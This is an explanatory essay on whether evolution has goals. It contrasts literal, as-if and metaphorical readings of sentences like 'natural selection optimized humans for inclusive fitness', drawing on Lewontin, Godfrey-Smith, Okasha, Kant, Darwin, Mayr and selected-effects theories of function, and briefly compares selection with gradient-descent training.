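# Does Evolution Have Goals? Literal, As-If and Metaphorical Readings of "Natural Selection Optimized for X"

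## Natural selection, and three ways to read talk of its goals

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how much they reproduce. Charles Darwin set out the idea in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), and biologists still use it to explain why organisms have parts that look made for a job. The explanation includes no planner, yet biologists, philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence still describe the process and its products in terms of goals. Darwin wrote of "final causes", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), his contemporaries disagreed over whether his theory had removed purpose from biology or revived it.

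Four sentences give an idea of the range:

- The heart is for pumping blood.
- The cactus grows spines to keep herbivores off.
- Selection favours cheats.
- Evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, reproductive success with effects on relatives counted in).

The heart sentence is about an organ, and cardiologists could hardly work without it. The cactus sentence is about what a whole plant does. The subject of the cheats sentence is selection itself, and the sentence about humans adds a quantity that evolution supposedly increased. All four might be true, but they would be true for different reasons and have different implications.

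### What natural selection needs

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring take after their parents in this respect. Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve as long as all three hold.

The list deliberately omits genes, because any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture. It also omits any struggle over scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, natural selection is under way, even though neither takes anything from the other.

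A small calculation shows one variant replacing another. Suppose two kinds of asexual organism differ in a single gene. One kind carries allele A and the other allele B, alleles being alternative forms of the same gene. Parents die after reproducing, offspring are exact copies, and A-carriers leave 1.1 offspring on average for every 1.0 that B-carriers leave. Write *p* for the share of A in the population and *W* for the average number of offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives the rule for the next generation in his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*:

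*p*′ = *pW*_A / (*pW*_A + (1 − *p*)*W*_B)

Suppose A starts at 1% of the population. It reaches about 1.1% after one generation, 10% after 25, 54% after 50, 93% after 75, and more than 99% after 100. Each step in the calculation uses the present frequencies and rates of reproduction, and nothing refers to generation 100. A's rise is the cumulative result of these steps, though someone who saw only the beginning and the end might well say that the population had been heading for A all along. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about the verbal summaries of Darwin and Lewontin, in which local, short-term advantage drives the change without foresight.

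The *W* in the formula measures fitness, the expected reproductive success of a variant in a given environment. "Expected" is meant in the statistical sense, so an organism with an even chance of leaving ten offspring or none has an expected number of five, though it will never leave exactly five. Biologists call the number it actually leaves its realized fitness. Godfrey-Smith thinks a biologist can get by with realized fitness alone. Expected fitness lets people say that lightning killed the fitter of two animals, so it matters whenever we ask whether a variant spread through some advantage or through luck.

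Inclusive genetic fitness counts the offspring an organism has through its own efforts plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of it, with each extra one weighted by relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964 to explain how helping could evolve. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own, which lets a full sister raise three more. Relatedness between full sisters is one half, so she loses 1 and gains 1.5, and an inherited tendency to help in this way can spread.

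### Why the minimal conditions do not guarantee design

Lewontin's three conditions are not quite sufficient for evolution by natural selection, although he called them necessary and sufficient in a later version of his summary, from 1985. Godfrey-Smith's chapter gives a small counterexample, adapted from Robert Brandon. A population has two large members and two small ones. The large ones have three offspring between them, two large and one small, and the small ones have one small offspring. The next generation therefore also has two large members and two small ones. Size varies, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and the large members reproduce more, but the population doesn't change because imperfect inheritance exactly cancels the effect of the difference in reproduction.

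There is a bigger gap for talk of goals, because a population can meet the conditions for natural selection, and change, without ever producing anything that looks designed. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) treats this as a matter of degree. A Darwinian population in the minimal sense is any collection of things with variation, heredity and reproductive differences. Paradigm cases can also produce new and complex adaptations. *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (O'Connor, 2012) lists five parameters on which populations differ. One of them concerns the fitness landscape, a function that assigns a fitness to each possible form of the organism.

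| Parameter | What it measures | What happens when it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | How reliably offspring resemble parents | Copying errors destroy improvements faster than they build up |
| Abundance of variation (V) | How much the members differ | Selection has little to work on |
| Competition (α) | How far one member's reproduction comes at another's expense | A successful variant does not displace the rest |
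| Smoothness of the landscape (C) | Whether small changes in form bring small changes in fitness | No path of small improvements exists, and the population gets stuck |
| Dependence on intrinsic character (S) | How far success depends on what a member is like, rather than on where it sits or what befalls it | Luck or position decides, and change is mostly drift |

For example, all five parameters are high in a population of swimming animals in which an eye is evolving from a patch of light-sensitive cells. Offspring reliably inherit the patch, which varies from animal to animal. A slightly deeper patch gives a slightly better sense of where the light comes from, so the fitness landscape is smooth. Animals with better patches escape more predators because they see better, and since the animals compete for food, their descendants crowd out others.

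Repetition turns this into an eye. Godfrey-Smith's chapter explains how selection can help to create something new although it can only sort variants that already exist. Suppose the next useful mutation works only in animals that already have a certain precursor, and occurs once in ten million births. If ten carriers of the precursor are born each generation, the mutation will take about a million generations to appear in one of them. If selection has raised the number of carriers born each generation to ten million, it should appear in one about once a generation. Selection spreads the precursor because it is useful now, and this increases the number of animals in which the next mutation would work.

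The cells of a single worker ant meet Lewontin's conditions, but their potential for change is very limited. The example comes from Kim Sterelny's contribution to *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues 2011), a symposium on the book of the same title. The cells reproduce, daughter cells resemble their parent, and mutations make some of them differ in ways that affect how much they divide. But S and α are both low. Whether an animal's cell has descendants in the next generation of animals depends mainly on whether it sits in the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. A body cell may divide faster than its neighbours, but its line ends with the body. Cells in a healthy body also compete far less than their free-living ancestors did, and cancer results when that restraint fails. The immune system in animals like us is an exception. It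 uses variation and selection among cells to produce antibodies that fit an invader, though it relies on machinery that evolved in populations of whole animals.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, likewise put cell growth within an organism among the marginal cases, and they add that fidelity can also be too high, because perfect copying would leave no new variants. The five parameters are not measurements, though. O'Connor imagines one population with a moderately smooth landscape throughout and another whose landscape is half flat and half rugged. Both could get the same average score for C but would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith himself calls the scheme a heuristic device. It is still good enough to block the inference from "this evolved by natural selection" to "so something must have optimized it".

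Arguments about AI often compare evolution with the training of neural networks, where the target quantity is explicit. A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function turns the network's performance on training examples into a single number, and lower is better. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. For example, with one parameter *w* and the loss (*w* − 3)², starting at *w* = 0 gives a loss of 9 and a slope of −6. A step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. In training, the programmers choose the loss and a computer calculates it, whereas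 nothing calculates fitness in a wild population.

### Literal, as-if and metaphorical

A sentence about evolution's goals can carry three readings.

On the **literal** reading, the sentence ascribes a real goal or a real optimization, and it is true or false as it stands. "She trains to win" is true if she intends to win. A heart intends nothing, so if "the heart is for pumping blood" is literally true, something other than an intention must make it true. Many philosophers look for this in the organism and its history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that X has the function Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Pumping blood fits this definition, since animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Holding up spectacles does not, since nobody has a nose for that reason. A reader who accepts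 the claim about hearts on these terms may infer something about why hearts exist, and that a heart that cannot pump is defective, but not that somebody designed the heart.

The sentence about humans claims much more when read literally. Natural selection would have to have driven inclusive genetic fitness itself upward, not something else that happened to rise along with it. If so, a reader could work out a good deal about humans from that quantity alone.

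The **as-if** reading treats the subject as though it had a goal, because doing so predicts or explains well under stated conditions. "The cactus grows spines to keep herbivores off" works like this. The conditions are that herbivores cost cacti offspring, that cacti have varied heritably in their spines, and that the surroundings have not changed too recently for selection to catch up. Given all that, one can ask what a plant would do if it wanted to avoid being eaten, and expect spines where browsing is heavy and the tissue is worth protecting. The sentence is then true to the extent that such expectations come out right and do better than guesses made without the pretence. The reader may infer more predictions of the same sort, within the same conditions. Put the cactus in a greenhouse and it will probably go on growing spines, which would be a strange thing for a plant to do if it really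 had the aim and knew where it was. (The same words can be taken literally, as a claim about what spines are for. Then Wright's test applies to them, and predictive success alone will not settle it.)

On the **metaphorical** reading, the sentence only suggests a likeness, and nothing follows from the goal-word itself. "Selection favours cheats" is shorthand for the claim that individuals who take a shared benefit without contributing to it leave more descendants than those who contribute. If that claim is true of the population in question, so is the sentence, and a reader may infer whatever the claim implies, though it is easy to infer more. George Williams argued in 1966 that a selfish mutant will usually flourish inside a cooperative group, which makes the favouring sound like a standing preference. But as Godfrey-Smith points out in his reply in the 2011 symposium, helping that reduces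 the helper's own fitness can survive when its benefits fall mostly on individuals who tend to pass the behaviour on. Cheats can therefore lose where helpers mostly meet helpers. This involves no change of preference, because "favours" only describes who left more descendants.

Daniel Dennett would resist sorting talk of goals into these readings. In the same symposium, he rejects any principled line between genuine agent-talk and the merely as-if kind, and he counts the mixture as a strength of evolutionary thinking. Godfrey-Smith, by contrast, warns against seeing evolution as a contest between agents. Dennett may well be right that nature contains no sharp line here, but the readings are still worth keeping apart because they support different inferences. A writer who draws a conclusion from the word "goal" should explain which inferences hold.

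"Evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness" can carry any of the three, and a writer can slide between them within a page, defending the metaphor and then drawing the literal conclusion. Seven questions, put in this order, make the slide visible:

1. Whose goal is it, the organism's or the process's? Evidence about a cactus is not evidence about selection.
2. If no mind is involved, which facts could make the purpose-word true?
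3. If the goal is supposed to belong to the process, does natural selection behave like a goal-directed system, and does it maximize anything? Pictures of populations climbing a landscape need checking here too.
4. Which property caused the reproductive success, and which ones merely came along with it?
5. Was selection the cause at all, or did chance, a bias in mutation or the way the organism develops produce the trait?
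6. What evidence would count against the explanation?
7. If the literal reading fails, does the as-if reading predict well enough to be worth the misunderstandings it may cause?

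## Settling whose goal is meant: the organism's or the process's

"The cactus grows spines to keep herbivores off" attributes a purpose to the plant, while "Mother Nature gave the cactus spines to keep herbivores off" attributes the same purpose to natural selection. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, calls these type 1 and type 2 agential thinking. He borrowed the phrase "agential thinking" from Godfrey-Smith to mean describing evolution with words we normally use of rational people, such as "goal", "interest" and "strategy". In type 1, the agent is something that evolved, usually an organism, while in type 2 it is the process of selection, as when Mother Nature is said to choose one variant and discard another.

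Okasha thinks type 1 thinking is often justified but type 2 tends to cause confusion. Darwin wrote in the type 2 way. In the Big Biology podcast episode *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, with Okasha as the guest, the hosts recall that Darwin depicted selection as always scrutinizing populations, keeping the good and eliminating the bad. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit 2021) reports that Darwin felt some unease about this. Veit agrees with Okasha. He allows that such talk may help learners, but argues that nobody needs it to understand evolution and that it has too often persuaded people that selection is heading somewhere. The question remains open, as the philosopher Hannah Rubin defended type 2 thinking in a 2019 response to Okasha's book.

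### What makes an organism like an agent

A cactus has no psychology, so it is fair to ask why anyone should describe it as if it had one. Robert Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, lists three grounds that Okasha gives:

- Many behaviours and processes are goal-directed, like a swallow's flight to a warmer place.
- Organisms are flexible, in that what they do depends on their surroundings.
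- Organisms have adaptations, meaning traits that give a fitness advantage and evolved for that reason.

In Okasha's view, genes show neither goal-directedness nor flexibility, so the only basis for describing them as agents is that they have adaptations. Natural selection doesn't even have adaptations, because it has no traits that spread by helping it outreproduce rival processes. It might still be goal-directed in some weaker sense, but that needs a separate test.

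The word "agent" causes trouble of its own. Okasha's *The Concept of Agent in Biology* (2024) separates four concepts:

- A minimal agent does things, as opposed to having things happen to it. A rat that moves its paw towards a lever is doing something, but a rat whose paw a scientist moves is not.
- An intelligent agent, as AI researchers use the term, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. A thermostat qualifies.
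- A rational agent, in the economist's sense, chooses consistently, as if it were maximizing some quantity.
- An intentional agent acts on its beliefs, desires and intentions.

By this standard, virtually all organisms are intelligent agents, but most are not intentional agents. A species isn't even a minimal agent, because extinction happens to it when its members die and is not something it does. By the same reasoning, a population does not act when it changes under selection.

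The paper also distinguishes two reasons for calling organisms agents. Some philosophers think that organisms really are agents, and that this sets them apart from other living things. Others treat an organism as if it were an agent because this helps explain how evolution shaped its behaviour. An organism built in a laboratory could still literally be an agent, but the second reason would not apply to it because it would have no history of selection to explain.

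Okasha is mostly interested in the as-if treatment. His example in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) is the worker honeybee, which eats eggs that other workers have laid. A biologist may say that the bee wants the queen's offspring reared instead, but its nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for this to plausibly explain why it eats the eggs. "Goal" here stands for the behaviour's evolutionary function.

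Okasha keeps talk of goals alongside talk of functions because, on his account, traits have functions whereas whole organisms have goals. Moving from traits to the organism requires a further assumption, which he calls unity of purpose. The organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, enhancing its fitness. The idea is modelled on people, whose behaviour we can no longer explain by what they want if their aims clash too badly or their actions keep defeating those aims. An organism has unity of purpose only if the genes behind its various traits gain and lose by the same outcomes.

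Bodies have evolved mechanisms that mostly bring this about. Fair meiosis, for instance, gives both copies of a gene the same chance of getting into an egg or a sperm, so a gene normally does well only if the whole animal does. Where such mechanisms work, agent-talk adds something to a list of functions, because it implies that the spines, roots and flowers of the cactus all serve the same goal.

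### Where unity fails: the male-sterile plant

Some flowering plants carry a gene that stops them from making pollen, although their seeds develop normally. Botanists call this cytoplasmic male sterility. The gene is in the mitochondria, which release energy inside cells and have a little DNA of their own. In most flowering plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation only through seeds, while genes in the nucleus pass through both seeds and pollen.

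Suppose, for example, that an ordinary plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A male-sterile plant fathers none, but it uses the resources it saves to produce 120 seeds.

| | Ordinary plant | Male-sterile plant |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds it makes | 100 | 120 |
| Seeds it fathers elsewhere | 100 | 0 |
| Offspring in all | 200 | 120 |
| Offspring with its mitochondrial genes | 100 | 120 |
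| Offspring with a given copy of a nuclear gene, on average | 100 | 60 |

The plant loses 40% of its offspring, and its nuclear genes are passed on less often as a result, but the mitochondrial gene gains 20% and spreads. As long as pollen is plentiful, sterility benefits the mitochondrial gene whenever a sterile plant makes more than 100 seeds, but it benefits the nuclear genes only above 200. Between 100 and 200 seeds, sterility helps the mitochondrial gene and harms the nuclear genes.

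Okasha concludes that male sterility cannot be a goal of the plant, though we can think of it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes, since it promotes their presence in later generations. Agent-talk about the plant breaks down only in part, because it still works for the roots and leaves, which serve the plant's reproduction.

Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent causes this conflict, because pollen then does nothing to spread a mitochondrial gene, but it also prevents another. A review of *Genes in Conflict* in the London Review of Books explains that if mitochondria from two parents mixed in one egg cell, the faster-dividing strain would win even if it harmed its host.

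Such conflicts are not rare. The biologist Robert Trivers recalls in *Genetic conflict within the individual* that he and Austin Burt needed 15 years to work through the literature on them, even leaving out bacteria and viruses. Okasha gives the example of a fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, in which some males carry an X chromosome whose genes kill the sperm that bear a Y. These males make far fewer sperm, and only the X benefits. He also describes an ant that, when infected with a parasite called the liver fluke, climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so the purpose that explains the climb is the fluke's, not the ant's.

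### Wilson's objections, and what Okasha can reply

Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle whether an organism counts as an agent, as Okasha wants it to. If a single trait that evolved for some other reason were enough to disqualify an organism, hardly any would qualify. Okasha plainly doesn't mean that, so unity must come in degrees. But we still count people as agents despite a great deal of inner conflict. If some disunity is tolerable, a plant's sterility is no obvious reason to treat its genes as the agent instead.

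Wilson also shows how easily we can keep treating the plant as the agent. We could say that it tolerates its mitochondrial genes, or that it "has decided on the whole to put up with male sterility". With a rich enough psychological vocabulary, we can describe almost any trait as something the organism allows. He makes a similar point about red fire ants, whose workers with one genotype at a gene called Gp-9 kill queens that have another. Proponents of the gene's-eye view see an allele eliminating its competitor, but Wilson suggests that the ant could be the agent, since it takes a whole ant to recognize and kill a queen. He thinks we should treat genes or groups as agents only when we have to, and that we have to less often than Okasha supposes.

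Okasha can accept the point about degrees. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* he himself speaks of partial disunity, and holds that organisms usually have the required unity "at least to a high degree of approximation". Veit also reads him as attributing agency by degrees. A distinction of degree can still have clear cases at either end, and a botanist can use it to decide which of a plant's traits to explain by the plant's goals.

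The objection that the plant tolerates sterility is weaker than it looks, because it would fit any finding, including a sterility gene in the nucleus or sterile plants that made 60 seeds instead of 120. Explaining sterility by the genes' interests commits us to more specific predictions. Genes that cause sterility at the plant's expense should sit in DNA that travels only through seeds, and they should spread only if sterile plants make more seeds. Nuclear genes that restore pollen production should then spread in response, as botanists have found in many species. Gardner and Ubeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, go further and claim that many molecular phenomena make sense only in terms of the genes' own evolutionary interests. If they are right, the need that Wilson asks for exists.

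Wilson is still right that no rule of language forces the move, and a biologist could instead track gene frequencies without referring to agents. But the sterile plant shows that anyone who wants to predict anything about pollen by talking about agents has to switch to a different agent.

The fire ants are a harder case for Okasha. He imagines a mouse gene that makes a mother kill any pup without a copy of it. The gene could spread, but the killings would leave her with fewer surviving offspring, which would be bad for most of her other genes, so we couldn't explain the behaviour by what the mouse is trying to achieve. The same test should apply to the ants. If killing a queen is bad for the rest of a worker's genome, the ant is the wrong agent to credit with the goal. If it is good for the rest of her genome, Wilson's description is at least as good as the genic one.

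More recent writers locate agency in different places. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, see growing recognition that genes and cells have agendas as well as organisms, which makes it puzzling that organisms are as cohesive as they are. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, agree that agency comes in degrees, but they say the degree depends on the number and depth of the hierarchical structures inside the agent. A plant might then have a high degree of agency even if its genes were in conflict.

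DiFrisco and Gawne (2024) are much more hostile. In *Biological agency*, they argue that it is theoretically unsound to claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Their criticism bears on philosophers who think organisms are literally agents. It does little to weaken the as-if treatment, which relies on natural selection to explain why organisms resemble agents.

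### Putting the bearer into the sentence

The four specimen sentences become easier to judge once each one names whoever is supposed to have the goal.

| Sentence | Who has the goal? | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is for pumping blood. | Nobody: a part has a function | Pumping blood is the function of an animal's heart. |
| The cactus grows spines to keep herbivores off. | The cactus, as if (type 1) | The cactus is built as if it wanted to survive and reproduce, and its spines serve that goal by keeping herbivores off. |
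| Selection favours cheats. | The process, by its grammar (type 2) | In this population, individuals that cheat leave more offspring than those that contribute. |
| Evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness. | Unclear | (a) Humans behave as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. (b) Natural selection was trying to maximize the inclusive fitness of humans. |

The sentence about humans combines two claims that need different evidence: (a) one about the organism's goal and (b) one about the process's goal. Studying how people behave could support (a) or count against it, but even behavior that fit (a) perfectly would not establish (b). Many writers probably mean only that, among our ancestors, heritable variants that raised their carriers' inclusive fitness tended to spread, which doesn't attribute a goal to either the organism or the process.

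Getting from (a) to (b) takes an argument that is easy to make without noticing:

1. Organisms act as if to maximize their fitness.
2. Natural selection made them that way.
3. Therefore natural selection aims at fitness.

The premises don't give the process an aim. A process can produce a result without aiming at it, as a stream does when it rounds its pebbles. The inference seems natural because it often works for artefacts. If a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, somebody wanted it at that temperature. We can infer this because we already know that thermostats have designers and that designers want things.

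The meaning of "fitness" also shifts between the first premise, where it is each organism's own, and the conclusion, which doesn't specify whose fitness selection is aiming at. This matters in the case of the male-sterile plant, because selection spreads both the mitochondrial gene that stops the pollen and the nuclear gene that restores it. An agent who wanted both would be working against itself, so natural selection fails the condition that Okasha sets for treating an organism as an agent. He also finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness. The first premise may still be a good guide to most of what the plant does.

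It is also a mistake to infer that organisms have no goals because evolution has none. As Okasha points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, organisms can behave in goal-directed ways even if the process that produced them is not goal-directed. A salmon, for example, can look for the stream where it hatched even if nothing intended it to.

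## Purposes without a mind: from Kant to Mayr

In 1628 William Harvey wrote that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood through the body. Before Darwin, the best available explanation of such a fact was that God had designed the heart for the job. Biologists no longer use that explanation, but they still say that the heart's function is to pump blood. Some philosophers conclude that such statements are now metaphors, because only minds have purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually add that biology could drop all such statements without changing in any essential way. Other philosophers look for a fact about organisms that makes the statements true even though nobody intended anything.

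### Kant's natural purposes

In the second part of the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant asks when we have to think of a natural thing in terms of purposes. Usefulness isn't enough. For example, the retreating sea left tracts of sand in northern Europe that suit pine trees very well, but we can explain the sand by the sea's retreat, without supposing that anyone meant it for pines.

Kant thinks organisms are different. He calls them natural purposes because each is, in a sense, both cause and effect of itself. A tree produces more trees of its kind, and it grows by turning outside matter into its own material. Its parts also sustain one another. The tree produces its leaves, for example, but dies if it is repeatedly stripped of them. In a watch, one wheel moves another but doesn't make it, and the watch cannot replace a missing part or produce more watches.

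In §75, Kant separates the claim that only a cause with intentions could have produced an organism from the claim that human beings can make sense of an organism only by thinking of such a cause. He accepts the second claim but thinks that nobody can establish the first, because we never observe intentions in nature and only add the idea to what we do observe. He therefore doesn't conclude that trees really have purposes. In his terms, the concept of a natural purpose is regulative (a rule for how to investigate) and not constitutive (part of what the thing is). Anatomists follow this rule when they assume that nothing in an animal is in vain and ask what each part does for the rest.

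This resembles the as-if reading, but Kant believed we have no alternative to it. He thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by laws without any intention behind them. But he allowed that nature might contain a hidden mechanism that produces living things without intention.

Darwin described a large part of that mechanism. Natural selection explains how parts can come to suit a whole that nobody had in mind, which had seemed to need an intention. It doesn't explain how a particular blade of grass grows. We may still find it useful to think of grass as if someone had designed it, but we can no longer say that we have to.

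### Whether Darwin kept final causes

In *Darwin was a Teleologist*, James Lennox (1993) argues that Darwin gave purposes in biology a new basis rather than removing them. In his notebooks, Darwin used "Final Cause" for the answer to "What is it for?", and once asked himself whether he was still entitled to the phrase. He kept using it in the *Origin*. When the botanist Asa Gray wrote in 1874 that Darwin had brought teleology back into natural science, Darwin replied, "What you say about Teleology pleases me especially".

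Lennox's best evidence is Darwin's work on primroses and cowslips. Every plant has both male and female organs, but some plants have a long style (the stalk that carries the pollen-receiving surface) and others have a short one. Darwin found that pollen from each kind fertilizes the other kind better than its own. The arrangement therefore encourages crosses between different plants, which produce more vigorous and more fertile offspring. Selection would favour the arrangement for this reason, so it exists because it promotes crossing. Darwin called the promotion of crossing its final cause.

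Michael Ghiselin, a biologist and philosopher, had already dismissed Darwin's supposed teleology as a myth when he replied to Lennox in *Darwin's language may seem teleological, but his thinking is another matter* (1994). He argues that Darwin's teleological metaphors have no bearing on what Darwin meant, and that anyone who calls Darwin's biology teleological has to define the word in a way that misses his contribution to modern science. Lennox thinks such denials assume that only a divine plan or an inner vital force could count as real teleology. For him, an explanation is teleological if a trait's good consequences explain why the trait is there. Ariew takes a middle position and holds that Darwin accepted part of Aristotle's teleology.

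The dispute is mostly about a word, as neither side needs to reject the explanation of the primroses. Lennox titled his rejoinder *Teleology by another name* (1994). But Darwin's primrose paper contains two kinds of purposive sentence. Darwin wrote that the two forms exist to favour crossing, and also that we do not know why nature should "strive after" it. Lennox is right about the first sentence, because it still explains why the two forms exist when we restate it in terms of ancestors and their offspring. Ghiselin's word "metaphor" fits the second, because the striving explains nothing in Darwin's argument.

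The bog orchid *Malaxis paludosa*, which Darwin studied, shows how misleading it can be to describe evolution as striving. The lip of its flower is at the top, where it would be if the ovary behind it didn't twist at all. But the ovary twists all the way round, twice as far as in most orchids. An agent who wanted the lip at the top would surely have untwisted the ovary instead. Darwin suggested that selection could use only the variants that the plant happened to produce, and that these were more twisted, not less.

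### Teleonomy, and Ayala's case for a goal of selection

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" in 1958 so that biologists could describe a system as end-directed without suggesting that future events bring themselves about. He was inspired by theories of feedback, which explain how a thermostat or a warm-blooded animal corrects its own errors. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this approach splits the problem in two. Feedback explains how a mammal keeps its temperature steady, and natural selection explains why mammals have that feedback system.

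Ernst Mayr, one of the leading evolutionary biologists of the twentieth century, made the division sharper. In 1961 he pointed out that people had used "teleology" both for the way an individual carries out its inherited DNA program and for the improvement of such programs over evolutionary history. He regarded only the first as purposive. By 1974 his scheme separated three things:

- **Law-governed end states.** A stone falls until it reaches the ground, and hot iron cools to the temperature of the room. Mayr called such processes teleomatic. They have an end point, but physical laws and circumstances are all that leads to it.
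- **Program-controlled behaviour.** A bird migrates, or a fertilized egg develops into a chick. Mayr reserved "teleonomic" for processes like these, in which a program guides what happens.
- **Adapted features.** A heart or an eye is not on its way to anything. We can ask what it is for because selection has fitted it to a task.

In Mayr's view, natural selection isn't goal-directed, because it only sorts variants by how well they have done in the environments they have lived in. Unlike a cactus seed, which contains instructions for producing spines, a population of cacti contains no instructions for what its members should be like in a million years.

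The geneticist Francisco Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, accepts nearly all of this biology, including the claims that selection is mechanistic, that it doesn't tend towards any particular kind of organism, and that it may end in a species' extinction. He still calls selection teleological in two ways. It results in increased reproductive efficiency, which we can therefore call its "end result or goal", and it produces organs and behaviours that are themselves directed at ends.

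Selection produces end-directed things, but this is weak evidence that it has an end of its own, because a process need not share the properties of its products. The appeal to reproductive efficiency is a stronger argument, but an end result is not always a goal. Ayala himself says that it makes no sense to explain a stone's fall teleologically, although the stone reliably ends up on the ground.

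Ayala also proposes that a feature is teleological if it is useful to the system that has it and this usefulness explains why it is there. The human hand passes this test, but selection itself fails it, which counts against his view. A population undergoes selection because its members differ heritably in how much they reproduce, whether or not selection has ever been useful to the population. So even if selection did always increase reproductive efficiency, which is a separate question, it would not be teleological by Ayala's own test, just as the falling stone is not.

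*Resolving teleology's false dilemma* criticizes Mayr's scheme on other grounds. It traces his account of teleonomy to an ancient assumption that anything with a goal must be free to reach or miss it, and so cannot be deterministic. It may well be right to reject this assumption, as the paper does, and doing so would make it easier to credit birds, or even thermostats, with goals. But it wouldn't give a population anything that functions as the bird's program does.

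Interest in teleonomy has revived in recent years. *Evolution 'On Purpose'* (Corning, Kauffman and colleagues, 2023) brings together biologists and philosophers who hold that the inner purposiveness of organisms has had a major influence on the history of life. This is plausible in some cases. Suppose birds on an island learn to eat a hard new seed. Strong beaks will then become more useful, and selection may favour them. If it does, the birds' pursuit of food will have affected how they evolve. The birds had a goal, which was to get food, but selection need not have had one.

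In a 2023 history of the term, Dresow and Love doubt whether "teleonomy" is a useful replacement for "teleology", let alone an indispensable one. Ayala had a similar worry in 1970. He wrote that a new word still needs explaining, and that biologists commonly used "teleonomic" only for self-regulating mechanisms. That usage leaves out the human hand, which doesn't regulate itself in the usual sense but is as clearly for something as any part of the body.

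### How a heart can be for pumping

Larry Wright defined a thing's function as the effect that explains why it is there. His definition covers hands as well as hearts, but it also covers things that seem to have no function. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose rubber hose springs a leak and releases chlorine gas, which knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The leak is still there because it releases the gas, so by Wright's definition, releasing the gas is the leak's function.

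Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) avoid this by tying functions to natural selection. On their "selected-effects" accounts, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. A leak in a hose has no ancestors that outreproduced other leaks, so it has no function. The heart does have one, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Among the ancestors of today's animals, hearts differed heritably in how well they pumped blood.
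2. Animals whose hearts pumped better left more offspring, because their tissues received more oxygen and nutrients.
3. The genes that build such hearts therefore spread, and selection later kept them common by weeding out worse variants.
4. Living animals inherited these genes and grow hearts because of them.
5. So animals have hearts today partly because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood.
6. A trait's function is the past effect that explains its presence in this way.
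7. So the function of the heart is to pump blood.

The first five steps are ordinary causal history, and the sixth is the definition. The pumping of earlier hearts explains today's hearts, so nothing in the argument runs backwards in time. No step requires selection to have aimed at pumping, or at anything else. "The heart is for pumping blood" is literally true in much the same way as "this mark is a scar", because both statements depend on how the thing got there.

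The history also explains why the thumping noise that hearts make isn't their function. The noise did nothing to help the ancestors reproduce. And it explains why we can say that a stopped heart has failed. The heart still has the function of pumping, because it belongs to a lineage of hearts that spread by pumping.

A trait can have a function without being designed for it, even in a sense of "designed" that involves no designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of female turtles, which dig nests in the sand with their flippers. Digging helps explain why turtles still have flippers, so on a selected-effects account it is one of the flippers' functions, but it would be odd to say that flippers are designed for digging. An eagle's wings are designed for soaring if soaring helped ancestral eagles reproduce and selection changed the wings in ways that made them better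 for soaring. Fossils might provide evidence about that change. In this sense of "designed", "Natural selection designed the eagle's wing for soaring" can be literally true as a claim about history.

Harvey seems to be a problem for these accounts, because he knew what the heart was for without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan answers that she is defining a theoretical term of modern biology, not analysing what people have always meant by "function". Neander thinks she is analysing a concept, but only the one the relevant scientists use. Both answers are reasonable, since Harvey could recognize a function without knowing what makes it one, just as people could recognize water long before they knew what it was made of.

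A trait's function can also change. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in courtship, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped in flight. Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that recent selection should determine a trait's present function. Critics object that "recent" is hard to define, and that claims about functions then become hard to test.

### Functions without a history of selection

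Robert Cummins (1975) thought that functions should explain what an organism can do, not why it has its parts. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen to its tissues, whatever the heart's history. The same analysis applies to the pistons in a car engine. It also fits the work of Harvey, who studied hearts to work out what they contribute, and of palaeontologists, who can seldom find out what selection favoured in an extinct animal.

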